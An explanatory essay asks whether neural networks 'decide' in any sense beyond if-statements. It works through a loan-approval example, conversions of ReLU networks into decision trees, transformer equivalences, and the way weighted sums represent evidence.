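# Do neural networks make decisions in any sense beyond conditional logic?

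## What does it mean to say that a program decides?

Programmers say that an if-statement decides which line of code runs next, and engineers say that a neural network decides whether a photograph shows a cat. An if-statement, or conditional, runs one piece of code when a test is true and another, or none, when it is false. A neural network is a function made up of many small weighted sums, which engineers use to recognise images, translate languages and generate text. Philosophers, computer scientists and courts disagree about whether "decides" means anything more for a network than it does for an if-statement.

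The disagreement has practical consequences because companies and governments have given such systems much of the work that officials and professionals used to do. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, mentions driving, medical diagnosis, banking, legal cases and military targeting. Someone refused a loan by such a system may reasonably ask whether anything decided to refuse it, or whether a sum merely came out below zero.

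### One loan program, two rules

Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant earns at least 30,000 a year and has never defaulted on a loan. Otherwise it refuses. A programmer can write this rule as one if-statement.

An engineer could build the same rule in hardware with a logic gate, a device that turns true/false inputs into one true/false output in a fixed way. An AND gate outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are true, which here are "income is at least 30,000" and "no past default". An analyst could draw the rule as a decision tree, a sequence of tests in which each answer leads to another test or to a final output, called a leaf. The first test is whether the applicant has a past default. If so, the tree ends at the leaf "refuse". Otherwise, it tests income and ends at "approve" or "refuse". All three versions give the same answer for every applicant.

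Now let the bank replace the rule with a single artificial unit, the building block of neural networks. A unit, as Jurafsky and Martin define it in their lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a further function to the result. A weight is a number that says how strongly one input pushes the sum up or down. The bank's unit takes income in tens of thousands and gives it a weight of 0.5. It takes a past default as 1 and a clean record as 0, with a weight of −2. The bias is −1, and the unit approves when the total is above zero:

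0.5 × income − 2 × default − 1 > 0

| Applicant | If-statement | Unit's sum | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 40,000, no default | approve | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 | approve |
| Earns 40,000, past default | refuse | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | refuse |
| Earns 70,000, past default | refuse | 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5 | approve |

The third applicant shows the difference. The if-statement rejects anyone who has defaulted, whatever they earn. The unit subtracts two points for a default, which a further 40,000 of income offsets.

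Yet the unit's rule can also be written as an if-statement. The sum passes zero when there is no default and income is above 20,000, or when there is a default and income is above 60,000, so the bank could write a program that approves applications in exactly those two cases. Nobody who saw only the applications and the answers could tell which version the bank's computer was running.

### From one unit to a network

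A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The loan unit outputs yes or no, but most modern units output a number. Many use the ReLU, a function that leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network that reads handwritten digits might take the brightness of each pixel as its input and end in ten units, one for each digit from 0 to 9. An engineer would say that the network has decided on a 7 when the unit for 7 produces the largest number.

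For all but the smallest networks, people set the weights by training, a procedure that repeatedly runs the network on examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Michael Nielsen's textbook chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* explains that yes-or-no units are poorly suited to this because a tiny change in a weight can flip a unit from 0 to 1 and disrupt everything downstream. With smooth units, a small change in a weight makes only a small change in the output, so training can improve the weights gradually. For the loan unit, the bank could collect records of old loans, note who repaid, and use training to find numbers to replace 0.5, −2 and −1. Once training stops, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network applies the same function to each new applicant, as the if-statement does.

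Science on Stage, a network of science teachers, compares the two kinds of program in its classroom unit *How do neural networks learn to make decisions?* Pupils first write a yes/no decision in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. Then they set the separating point of a single artificial neuron by hand (a "human decision", in the unit's terms), and finally they let a training procedure find it (an "artificial decision"). The neuron does the same sum whether the pupils or the training procedure set its numbers.

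### The branching sense

Computing had a technical use for "decision" long before neural networks became common. The flowchart came from industry. Frank Gilbreth presented it to American mechanical engineers in 1921, and Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann adopted it for computer programs in the late 1940s, according to the engineering association IEEE. A diamond in a flowchart marks a decision. *Flowchart symbols* (1973), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defined the symbol as a "decision or switching type operation" that determines which of several paths to follow. ISO's later *Documentation symbols and conventions for data, program and system flowcharts* (1985) is more exact: the symbol has one entry and may have several exits, and evaluating the conditions written inside it activates exactly one exit. Both definitions treat "decision" and "switching"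 alike, and neither mentions reasons, goals or a decider.

Decision tables work similarly. ISO's *Specification of single-hit decision tables* (1984) describes a table that lists all the contingencies in a problem and the action for each. Any set of conditions must satisfy exactly one rule. An optional "ELSE" rule covers any conditions the other rules don't. The bank's first program would need one column (income at least 30,000, no default, approve) and an ELSE rule for refusal.

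All these uses share what one may call the branching sense of "decide", in which a system decides when its output depends on a test of its input. It is the weakest of the available senses, and people kept using it when they began to work with neural networks. For a unit with two inputs, the points where the sum is zero form a line, which Jurafsky and Martin call the "decision boundary". In discrimination law, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) uses "decision" to mean the output of an algorithm's procedure.

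The computer scientist Cheng Tan gives the broadest current definition in *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026). A decision point consists of a set of options, the information available at the time, and a criterion for judging the outcome. A decider is any map from the information to the options. Tan counts humans, fixed rules and neural networks as deciders, and gives "take *this* branch" as an example of a decision that a running program makes. The criterion is part of the decision point and need not appear in the decider. The bank may judge its loan program by the money it loses on bad loans, but the if-statement still decides under Tan's definition, even though it contains no reference to losses.

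Developers now combine both uses of the word in a single line of code. Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a programming guide from a company that hosts many open AI models, illustrates one simple design with `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()`. An LLM, or large language model, is a neural network trained to produce text, and here its output supplies the answer to an ordinary if-statement's test. The guide grades systems on a scale of "agency", according to how much the model's output controls the program. The scale runs from no control, through a single choice between paths like this one, to systems in which the model writes and runs its own code. But it measures how much control the programmer has given the model, not how the model produces its output, so replacing the model here with a coin toss would leave the grade unchanged.

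### The deflationary view

If every program that tests a condition decides, there seems to be little point in saying that a neural network does. On this deflationary view, the engineer who says so is right, because the network's output depends on its input, but a car park barrier that lifts for a valid ticket decides in the same sense.

The arithmetic of units gives the view some support. Nielsen describes a single yes-or-no unit as "a device that makes decisions by weighing up evidence", and gives the example of someone wondering whether to attend a cheese festival. Good weather has a weight of 6, company and nearby public transport have a weight of 2 each, and the output is "go" if the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5, the answer depends on the weather alone, because the other two together reach only 4. The unit is then equivalent to the rule "if the weather is good, go".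 With a threshold of 3, company and transport together are enough for a "go" even in bad weather. The unit adds up the same weights in both cases, so saying only that "it weighs the evidence" would miss the difference.

Nielsen also shows that a unit can serve as a logic gate. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of −2, and a bias of 3. The sum is 3 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and −1 when both are 1. The unit outputs 0 only in the last case, which makes it a NAND gate, and engineers can build any logical function from NAND gates. Nielsen finds this somewhat disappointing because units begin to look like "merely a new type of NAND gate". Networks can also be translated into conditional logic. The loan unit became one if-statement, and researchers have converted whole networks into decision trees.

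*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) objects to the word for a different reason, arguing that to say AI systems "decide" is to assume agency in tools whose purposes come from outside. Where the output varies by chance, as with ChatGPT, the developers built the chance in, so on this argument the decision was theirs. Critics of this kind would not apply the word to networks at all, while the deflationist applies it to anything that performs a test, but in practice both treat "the network refused the loan" as shorthand for "the bank adopted a procedure, and the procedure gave 'refuse'".

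This seems right as an account of much everyday talk. A programmer can understand the line from Hugging Face using only the branching sense, and a lawyer can discuss discriminatory outputs at length without settling whether anything chose them. But the deflationist's conclusion does not follow, because even if everything with a test decides in a weak sense, some things may also decide in a stronger one. A bank manager's output also depends on the applicant's income and record, and few people think that this fully describes what the manager does. The point about outside purposes is not conclusive either, since a loan officer works to purposes that the bank has set and still makes decisions.

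The simplicity of a network's parts does not by itself settle whether the network makes decisions. List, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, observes that a human being is made of cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out choice, they would rule it out in people too. This removes one objection to saying that a network chooses, but it gives no reason to think that any network does.

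### What a stronger sense would have to do

It seems fair to require that a stronger sense of "decide" apply to some systems and not others. It would not be useful if every program with a test satisfied it, since it would then be the same as the branching sense, or if nothing did, not even people. List argues similarly that a definition of free will requiring the power to break the laws of nature would exclude everyone, so no judge could use it to tell a premeditated crime from a sleepwalker's accident. The stronger sense can come in degrees, as long as systems differ in how far they meet it.

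The sense of "decides" must also support a prediction or explanation that "the output depends on the input" does not. Both of the bank's programs refuse the applicant with an income of 40,000 and a past default. Knowing that the output depends on the input doesn't help this applicant, but knowing that income can make up for a default gives some help, because it predicts that a large enough raise would lead to approval. That prediction is correct for the unit and false for the if-statement. Someone could check this difference, but whether it amounts to deciding is a separate question.

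List applies a similar standard to agency. We explain the motion of planets by impersonal causes, but we explain what people do by their goals and the options open to them. List asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to view an AI system in terms of goals and options too.

A proposal needs to both distinguish some systems from others and help predict what they will do. "Has more than a million weights" distinguishes systems but barely helps predict what any of them will do with a loan application. "Obeys the laws of physics" supports many predictions, but it can't distinguish systems because it is true of everything.

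Philosophers, computer scientists and courts have proposed several meanings of "decide". The least demanding is that a system decides when it weighs evidence, adding up considerations so that a strong one can outweigh another. A stricter proposal is that it must represent several possible actions, predict the result of each, and select among them by those results. Some people hold that a system decides when it has learned its rule from examples instead of being given it by a programmer. Dennett's "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It suggests that a system decides if this treatment predicts its behavior best, and by that standard even a thermostat may decide. Others reserve the word for a system that forms an intention, a settled commitment to do one thing and not another, which on some accounts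 only a mind can have.

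## Is a neural network just a very large set of if-statements?

The comparison between neural networks and logic is older than the practice of training networks. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled the brain as a net of neurons that each either fire or stay silent. A neuron fires when the number of its incoming connections active at the same moment reaches its threshold. They proved that for any such net without loops, one can write a logical formula for each neuron that is true exactly when the neuron fires. They also proved that for any formula of a certain kind, one can build a net that computes it.

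A present-day version uses units that output 1 when their weighted sum reaches the threshold and 0 when it does not:

| Gate | Weights | Threshold | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 2 | both inputs are 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 1 | at least one input is 1 |
| NOT | −1 | 0 | the input is 0 |

McCulloch and Pitts's nets had no separate NOT gate. Every neuron had a threshold above zero, so none could fire without input, and the nets computed "A and not B" instead. A neuron with a threshold of zero can fire without input, so it can compute NOT by itself.

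These gates are enough to build an if-statement. "If t then a, otherwise b" is equivalent to "(t AND a) OR ((NOT t) AND b)", which takes four units. So a network can do whatever if-statements do with true/false values. This does not show that a trained network is a set of if-statements, because its inputs may be incomes or pixel brightnesses, and its weights come from training rather than being chosen to form gates. Showing that it is requires deriving the if-statements from the trained network itself.

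### From a ReLU network to a tree

For networks of ReLU units, this derivation takes only school algebra. A ReLU unit is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" when it outputs zero. If we know which units are on for a particular input, we can cross out the rest. The remaining units only multiply by constants and add, so together they simplify to one weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant.

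In symbols, a network with one layer of ReLU units between input and output computes

W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the two layers, and b₁ and b₂ hold the biases. D is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. Once D is fixed, the expression multiplies out to (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂), which is a linear function of x.

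We can find out which units are on by testing whether each unit's sum is above zero. In the first layer, this is a weighted sum of the inputs. In a later layer, it depends on which earlier units are on, but once we know that, it also reduces to a weighted sum of the original inputs. So if we test the units one at a time, layer by layer, the tests form a decision tree. Each level of the tree corresponds to a unit, and each path corresponds to an on/off pattern and ends in a leaf with the linear function that the network applies under that pattern.

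*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) gives an example with two inputs and two units, here called A and B. A's sum is x₁ − x₂ + 1. B's sum is −4x₁ + x₂ + 4, plus four times A's output. If A is off, B's test is whether −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 is at least zero. If A is on, four times its output is 4x₁ − 4x₂ + 4, so the x₁ terms cancel and B's test becomes whether −3x₂ + 8 is at least zero. The tree therefore has one test for A, two tests for B, and four leaves.

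An even smaller network shows that some leaves may be useless. It has one input x and adds the outputs of two units to give ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Two units have four on/off patterns.

| Unit for x | Unit for −x | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x above 0 | x |
| off | on | x below 0 | −x |
| off | off | only x = 0 | 0 |
| on | on | none | – |

No number is both above and below zero, so the last pattern never occurs. The third pattern occurs only at zero, where −x gives the right answer anyway. The patterns therefore reduce to "if x is positive return x, else return −x", which is how a programmer would write the absolute value function.

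Villani and McBurney (2023) proved in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* that for every feedforward ReLU network (one in which signals run from input to output without loops), there is a tree that gives exactly the same output for every possible input. The deflationist is therefore right that conditional logic can reproduce everything this kind of network does.

Each test in these trees uses a weighted sum of all the inputs, whereas the bank's loan tree tests one fact at a time, such as whether there is a past default. Researchers call trees with weighted-sum tests "oblique" or "multivariate". The conversion keeps the weighted sums and puts them in the conditions of the if-statements. A tree that can test only one yes/no fact at a time can need far more leaves, for example to compute a majority vote.

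### From a tree to a network

A decision tree can also be converted into a neural network. In *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024) replace each test in a tree with a pair of ReLU units. One receives the test's sum and the other receives its negative, so exactly one of them is positive. Each leaf becomes an output unit that adds up all the pairs, except for any unit that is positive only when one of the leaf's own tests fails. For the leaf whose tests all hold, the omitted units are all zero, so it has the largest total.

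We can try this on the bank's original rule. The tests are "default − 0.5 is positive" and "income − 3 is positive", with income in tens of thousands. Consider the applicant who earns 70,000 and has defaulted. The default pair gives 0.5 and 0, and the income pair gives 4 and 0. The leaf "refuse because of default" skips only the unit for "no default" and totals 4.5. The leaf "approve" has to skip the 0.5 and totals 4. The leaf "refuse because of low income" totals 0. The network refuses, as the if-statement does, whereas the bank's single unit approved the same person. (Someone who earns exactly 30,000 falls on the boundary, and the network needs a rule for ties.)

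*Editable XAI* (2026) describes another exact conversion, for trees that a user has written by hand. One unit represents each test's outcome, and another unit combines two outcomes, p and q, by computing ReLU(p + q − 1). The result is 1 when both outcomes are 1 and 0 otherwise, so this unit is an AND gate.

Neural networks can carry out rigid rules as well as flexible ones, so we cannot tell which kind a system follows just from knowing that it is a neural network.

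### How large the tree gets

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, trained a small network to compute y = x² from 5,000 examples with x between −2.5 and 2.5. It had four hidden units, that is, units between the input and the output. They were "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply a negative sum by 0.3 instead of replacing it with zero, but they still have two states each and the derivation works in the same way. Four units give 2⁴ = 16 leaves. Many of the tests turned out to be redundant: once x is below −1.16, for example, there is no point in testing whether it is below 0.32. Removing these left five leaves. Written out as a program, the whole network is:

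```
if x < -1.16:        return -3.67x - 3.22
else if x < 0.11:    return -1.00x - 0.12
else if x < 0.32:    return  2.37x - 0.50
else if x <= 1:      return  0.55x + 0.09
else:                return  3.47x - 2.83
```

This is a good explanation of the network because it lets us predict where the network will go wrong. At x = 2 the last line gives 4.11, close to the right answer of 4. At x = 10, far outside the training examples, it gives 31.87 instead of 100. Around x = 0.1 the network returns a negative number, although squares are never negative. Aytekin also points out that the breakpoints are not symmetrical around zero, so the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square.

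But the number of leaves doubles with every unit. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units already gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion. Lee and Jaakkola study a variant, the "locally constant network", whose output depends only on which ReLU units are on. They prove that these networks and oblique decision trees can represent exactly the same functions. A network needs only M units to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, which would need 2^M − 1 separate tests if written out. The network can be so much smaller because its paths share weights.

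These figures count every on/off pattern, including any that no input can produce. The number of possible patterns depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer unit's test draws a straight line across a plane, and 64 lines can cut a plane into at most 2,081 regions. A loan network whose only inputs were income and past default could therefore produce at most 2,081 of the 2⁶⁴ patterns in its first layer. With 64 or more inputs, all of them can occur, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels.

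Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) take advantage of this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*. Their algorithm adds a branch only after checking that some input could reach it. They prove that the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed. They converted networks that steer a simulated car up a hill or balance a pole on a cart, tasks with two and four inputs, and each conversion took less than a minute.

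More recent methods use data to prune the tree. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace the path that each input takes through the network and merge the paths into one tree. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, likewise build only the branches that the training examples reach. They estimate that for 10,000 hidden units their method would take 3 to 30 minutes, while an earlier exact method would take around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. Their method would still need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

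In tests by Monke and colleagues, the tree and the network had the same accuracy on every data set. A network with 12 hidden units that sorts irises into three species became a tree of 114 nodes. One with 96 hidden units that predicts the type of forest on a patch of land became a tree of 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 for every example in the data. A few networks became a single linear function with no branches, which the researchers took as a sign that those networks were more complex than their data required.

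When the tree is pruned by data, a new input may produce an on/off pattern that no training example produced, and the tree will lack a branch for it until someone adds one. The pruned tree therefore matches the network on the cases it has covered, while Villani and McBurney's theorem covers every possible input.

The tree's size also limits its use as an explanation. In the forest example, following one patch of land through the tree takes up to 96 tests, each on a weighted sum of 54 measurements. Nobody would find that easier to understand than the network. The five-line program for x² is useful because it is short, but a program made of if-statements can also be very long. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand directly, and they use them to calculate how much each input contributed to the result. They also say that image tasks may still be too large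 for the method. The forest tree is the largest whose size they report, and it comes from a network that is tiny by current standards.

### Smooth units and transformers

The derivation depends on each unit having a small number of states, but many networks use smooth functions, whose slope changes continuously. Aytekin claims that any network with any unit function is equivalent to a decision tree, and treats smooth functions as having infinitely many straight pieces. Even one such unit makes the tree infinitely wide, and Aytekin concedes that this "might not be a useful result". Nobody could write or run a program with infinitely many branches. A network with smooth units therefore cannot be converted exactly into a finite tree.

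One can approximate a smooth function with many short straight pieces, but Monke and colleagues warn that the number of pieces soon makes the tree unmanageable. A smooth function at the very end of a network is less of a problem, because they can leave it out of the tree and apply it to the result afterwards.

The difficulty is greater for large language models, most of which are transformers, networks in which a step called attention works out how much each word should draw on the others. Attention normally uses a smooth function, and it also multiplies quantities computed from the input. Villani and McBurney show that when a network multiplies the outputs of two layers, fixing the on/off pattern no longer leaves a linear function, because products of inputs remain. So even a transformer with ReLU units would not turn into the kind of tree described above.

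Researchers have found a different equivalence for transformers. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) uses a theorem about C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many symbols so far meet some condition and then compare the counts. A typical task is to check whether brackets balance. A program can count the opening and closing brackets, verify that the closing ones never get ahead, and verify that the totals match at the end. According to the theorem, a C-RASP program of depth k can recognise a given set of strings exactly when a transformer with k layers can, provided that the transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits. (Depth here means roughly how many counting steps build on one another.)

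The theorem partly supports the deflationist, since comparing two counts is a conditional test. But it covers only accepting or rejecting strings, a much narrower task than writing text, and counting over a whole string is a different operation from following a path down a decision tree. The theorem supports the claim that certain transformers are equivalent to certain programs, and programs can do many things besides branching.

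In principle, someone could replace a language model with a list of if-statements, one for each possible input, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the model accepts only a limited amount of text. But the same is true of anything with finitely many possible inputs, including a bank manager who only ever sees a two-page form. A lookup table of the manager's answers would not show that the manager never made a decision.

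### The same answers by different steps

All these conversions preserve the output for each input, but they change the steps in between, sometimes greatly. For the x² example, Aytekin counted 16 multiplications and additions and four comparisons per input in the network, against two multiplications and additions and an average of 2.6 comparisons in the tree. For a second small task, the network stores 15 numbers and its tree stores 39. In general, the network computes every unit for each input, while the tree computes only one path but has to store all of them.

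The difference also affects how hard it is to prove things about the two systems. Chang and colleagues used an automatic solver to check whether a controller would always get the simulated car up the hill within a given number of time steps. The solver ran for more than 60,000 seconds on the network once the limit exceeded 38 steps, and on the equivalent tree once it exceeded 64. A different method of checking was up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network. Because the two controllers behaved identically, the difference in checking time came entirely from how each one computes its answer.

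A network and its tree also differ in how changes affect them. In Lee and Jaakkola's example, raising A's bias from 1 to 2 changes both A's own test and the test that B applies when A is on, which goes from −3x₂ + 8 to −3x₂ + 12. In the tree these are separate tests, and an engineer could edit one without affecting the other. So a network and its tree that now agree on every input might disagree after one more round of training on the same example.

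Different networks can also compute the same function. McCulloch and Pitts remarked that there is always an indefinite number of differently connected nets for the same formula. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) develops this for modern networks, using a logic in which a statement's truth can take any value from 0 to 1. The method converts a ReLU network into a formula, simplifies it by the rules of the logic, and converts the result back into a network. In one example, part of the formula can contribute only if x is greater than y and y is greater than x, which is impossible. Deleting that part reduces the network to a single unit without changing its output for any input.

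McCulloch and Pitts saw the limits of this kind of result from the start. They knew that real nervous systems change as they learn, but argued that their calculus could replace them with an imaginary net whose connections never change. They warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They believed learning was a lasting physical change that survives sleep and coma, and no such change occurs in the imaginary net.

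If deciding consists only in giving certain outputs for certain inputs, then a ReLU network and its equivalent decision tree decide in exactly the same sense, and the deflationist is right about those networks. Several of the stronger proposals, however, concern how a system arrives at its output. To compare two actions by their likely results, a system has to represent both actions at some point, and a list of inputs and outputs doesn't show whether it did. The existence of an equivalent tree isn't evidence either way, because one could be drawn up whether or not the system makes such comparisons.

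### Code without branches

A neural network's code contains hardly any if-statements. The program runs the same instructions on every input. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and does the same for the next layer.

This causes trouble for software testers, as Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore*. Testers often measure "code coverage", the share of a program's code that their test inputs run. In ordinary software, low coverage is a warning, because a fault may sit in a branch that no test has taken. For most of the neural network systems that Pei and colleagues examined, a single randomly chosen input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the units. Full coverage was therefore almost no evidence that a system was safe. In one self-driving system, the network correctly turned left for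 an image of a road, but turned right and hit the guardrail for a slightly darker version, even though both images ran the same code.

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring "neuron coverage" instead, the share of units whose output exceeds some threshold at least once during testing. They point out that a unit with an output of zero has no influence on the units after it, so different inputs take something like different routes through a network. A deflationist could fairly call these routes branches, though they would be branches in the network's mathematics that someone reading the program would not find.

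A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, often removes the branches from ordinary if-statements as well. It does this to save time, because processors predict which way a branch will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong. Leroy's *If-conversion optimization* describes how one compiler can replace a statement of the form "if the condition holds, set x to a₁, otherwise set x to a₂" with a "select" operation, which takes both values and keeps one. The compiler can do this only if computing a₁ and a₂ can never fail. Integer division doesn't qualify, for instance, because the program would then divide even when the if-statement was there to prevent dividing by zero.

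The comments in *EarlyIfConversion.cpp*, a file in the widely used LLVM compiler tools, describe the same idea, in which the processor executes the instructions from both sides of the branch and one further instruction selects the result. *Eliminate Branches by Melding IR Instructions* (2025) extends this with a method that lines up the instructions on the two sides, merges those that match, and fills the gaps with harmless extra instructions until no branch remains. LLVM can also do the reverse, turning selects back into jumps when it estimates that jumps would be faster.

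The bank's rule is easy to write in this way. Let the processor compare the applicant's income with 30,000 and record 1 if it is high enough and 0 if not. Let "default" be 1 or 0 as before. Then the answer is

approve = (income is at least 30,000) × (1 − default)

For this, the processor performs one comparison, one subtraction and one multiplication, all three for every applicant. If having a branch were what made a program decide, then whether the bank's program decided would depend on the compiler, even though the source code and all the answers were the same.

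The comparison with 30,000 is a test whether or not the processor jumps afterwards, and the branching sense of "decide" requires only a test. A ReLU network also decides in this sense, since each of its units behaves differently above and below zero, so counting tests doesn't distinguish it from the if-statement. Counting jumps in the machine code would separate programs that do the same thing. Neither count can identify the systems that decide in any stronger sense.

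## What does adding up weighted evidence do that a chain of tests does not?

Weighing evidence is the least demanding of the stronger senses of "decide", and a single unit can do a simple form of it. Suppose a committee of three decides each of the bank's loan applications by majority vote. If each yes is 1 and each no is 0, a unit can find the majority with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. For a committee of 101, it needs 101 weights of 1 and a threshold of 51.

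A decision tree that tests one vote at a time can do this too. With three voters, the tree reads two votes, stops if they agree, and reads the third if they differ. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023), in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees*, draw a tree for this task. It has six leaves. For larger committees, the unit and the tree differ enormously in size:

| Voters | Weights in the unit | Leaves in the smallest tree |
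|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 15 | 15 | 12,870 |
| 101 | 101 | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

To see why, suppose there are 2k − 1 voters, so that k votes make a majority. An "approve" leaf is correct only if at least k voters on its path voted yes. With fewer, the untested voters might all have voted no, and the committee would have refused.

If a committee has exactly k yes votes, its path through the tree must test all k of them. If a different set of k voters says yes, at least one vote on that path becomes a no, so the new committee must end at a different leaf. The tree therefore needs a separate "approve" leaf for each way of picking k voters out of 2k − 1, written C(2k − 1, k). By the same argument, refusals by a single vote need the same number of "refuse" leaves. The total is 2 × C(2k − 1, k), which equals C(2k, k). A tree that reads the votes in order and stops once either side has k of them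 has exactly this many leaves, so it is the smallest possible. *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams, and Neural Networks* (Kumano and Akutsu, 2022) proves a more general version, for several trees that vote among themselves.

The tree is so large because its paths never rejoin. The outcome of a vote depends only on how many members said yes, so paths with the same numbers of yes and no votes can be merged. This turns the tree into a binary decision diagram, which needs only k² tests, or 2,601 for the committee of 101. A loop that adds 1 to a counter for each yes, with one if-statement at the end, is even shorter to write. So conditional logic can handle majority votes compactly, but both of these solutions do it by keeping a count, as the unit does.

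Random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the answer, also rely on counting. As Akutsu and colleagues point out, each of 101 trees can test one input vote and output the result, and the forest then adds up the outputs.

Something similar is true of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. In the 1980s, circuit theorists including Johan Håstad proved that with a fixed number of layers, the number of gates needed to compute a majority vote grows faster than any power of the number of voters, even if each gate can take any number of inputs. If the number of layers can grow with the number of voters, a modest number of gates is enough, because they can form a circuit that adds up the votes.

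### A task that one unit cannot do

On other tasks, a small tree beats a single unit. Suppose the bank asks two credit agencies whether an applicant has ever defaulted. It flags the application if exactly one agency reports a default, since one of the records must then be wrong. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. A tree with four leaves can compute it by testing the first report and then the second.

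No single unit can flag an application only when exactly one of the two agencies reports a default. Such a unit gives the two reports weights a and b, and flags the application when the weights of the reported defaults add up to at least a threshold t. If neither agency reports a default, the sum is 0 and the unit must not flag the application, so t is above 0. Either report alone must trigger the flag, so a and b are each at least t. Then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit also wrongly flags applications when both agencies report a default.

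The unit fails on exclusive-or because an input with a positive weight always raises the sum. Exclusive-or requires the second agency's report to count in favour of a flag when the first agency reports nothing, and against it when the first reports a default. A weighted sum can make an input count for more or less, but it can't change whether that input counts for or against a flag from case to case.

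A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if at least one agency reports a default, another outputs 1 if both do, and the final unit subtracts the second output from the first. Kumano and Akutsu show how to extend this to any number of inputs, so that a network with about d units can check whether an odd number of d inputs are 1. A tree for this task needs 2^d leaves, because any untested input could change the answer. They also prove that a three-layer network can reproduce any tree of this kind with a number of units roughly proportional to the tree's size. Networks with a few layers are therefore never much larger than equivalent trees, and are sometimes vastly smaller.

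### Weights as evidence

The committee's weights only count votes, but weights can also measure the strength of evidence. Suppose one applicant in five defaults, so the odds of default are 1 to 4. The bank knows two warning signs. A missed phone bill is three times as common among people who later default as among people who repay, and a job held for less than six months is four times as common. Statisticians call the numbers 3 and 4 likelihood ratios.

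Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the odds once the bank has seen a sign:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the two signs are independent among defaulters, and also among repayers, the bank can multiply by both ratios. For an applicant with both signs, the odds of default are 1/4 × 3 × 4 = 3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

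log(1/4) + log 3 + log 4 = −1.39 + 1.10 + 1.39 = 1.10

This has the same form as a unit's sum, with the starting odds as the bias and each sign adding its own amount of evidence. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, an early mathematical study of such units, Minsky and Papert note that maximum-likelihood decisions from independent experiments lead to this kind of weighted sum.

A working unit must also allow for the absence of a sign, which is evidence too. Say that 60 per cent of defaulters and 20 per cent of repayers have missed a phone bill, and that 60 per cent of defaulters and 15 per cent of repayers have a new job. The unit's sum is then

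−2.83 + 1.79 × missed bill + 2.14 × new job

where each sign is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With both signs the sum is again 1.10. With neither it is −2.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 6 per cent.

The weights of a trained network need not have this meaning. If losing a job tends to cause both signs, adding their separate values counts the same fact twice. Training partly corrects for this by adjusting all the weights together, but then a weight no longer measures the strength of one sign by itself. In later layers, the inputs are the outputs of other units, and it may be unclear what they are evidence for. Some weights express preferences rather than evidence. In Nielsen's cheese festival example, the weight of 6 for good weather reflects how much someone dislikes getting wet.

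### Accumulating evidence to a bound

Neuroscientists have used the same mathematics to explain how brains make simple decisions. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, define a decision as a deliberative process that ends in "the commitment to a categorical proposition", and compare it to a jury that takes time to weigh the evidence before giving a verdict. They separate the "decision variable", a running total of the evidence, from the rule that determines when the total is large enough to commit.

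For example, a bag might hold two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it as many times as they like before saying which it is. Each head adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to the total in favour of the trick coin, and each tail subtracts 0.223. To be wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the person should stop at about +2.94 and answer "trick", or at −2.94 and answer "fair". Seventeen heads in a row would be enough for "trick". With the usual mixture of heads and tails, it takes about 130 tosses on average to identify the trick coin. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this test in the 1940s, and no other test reaches the same error rates with fewer tosses on average.

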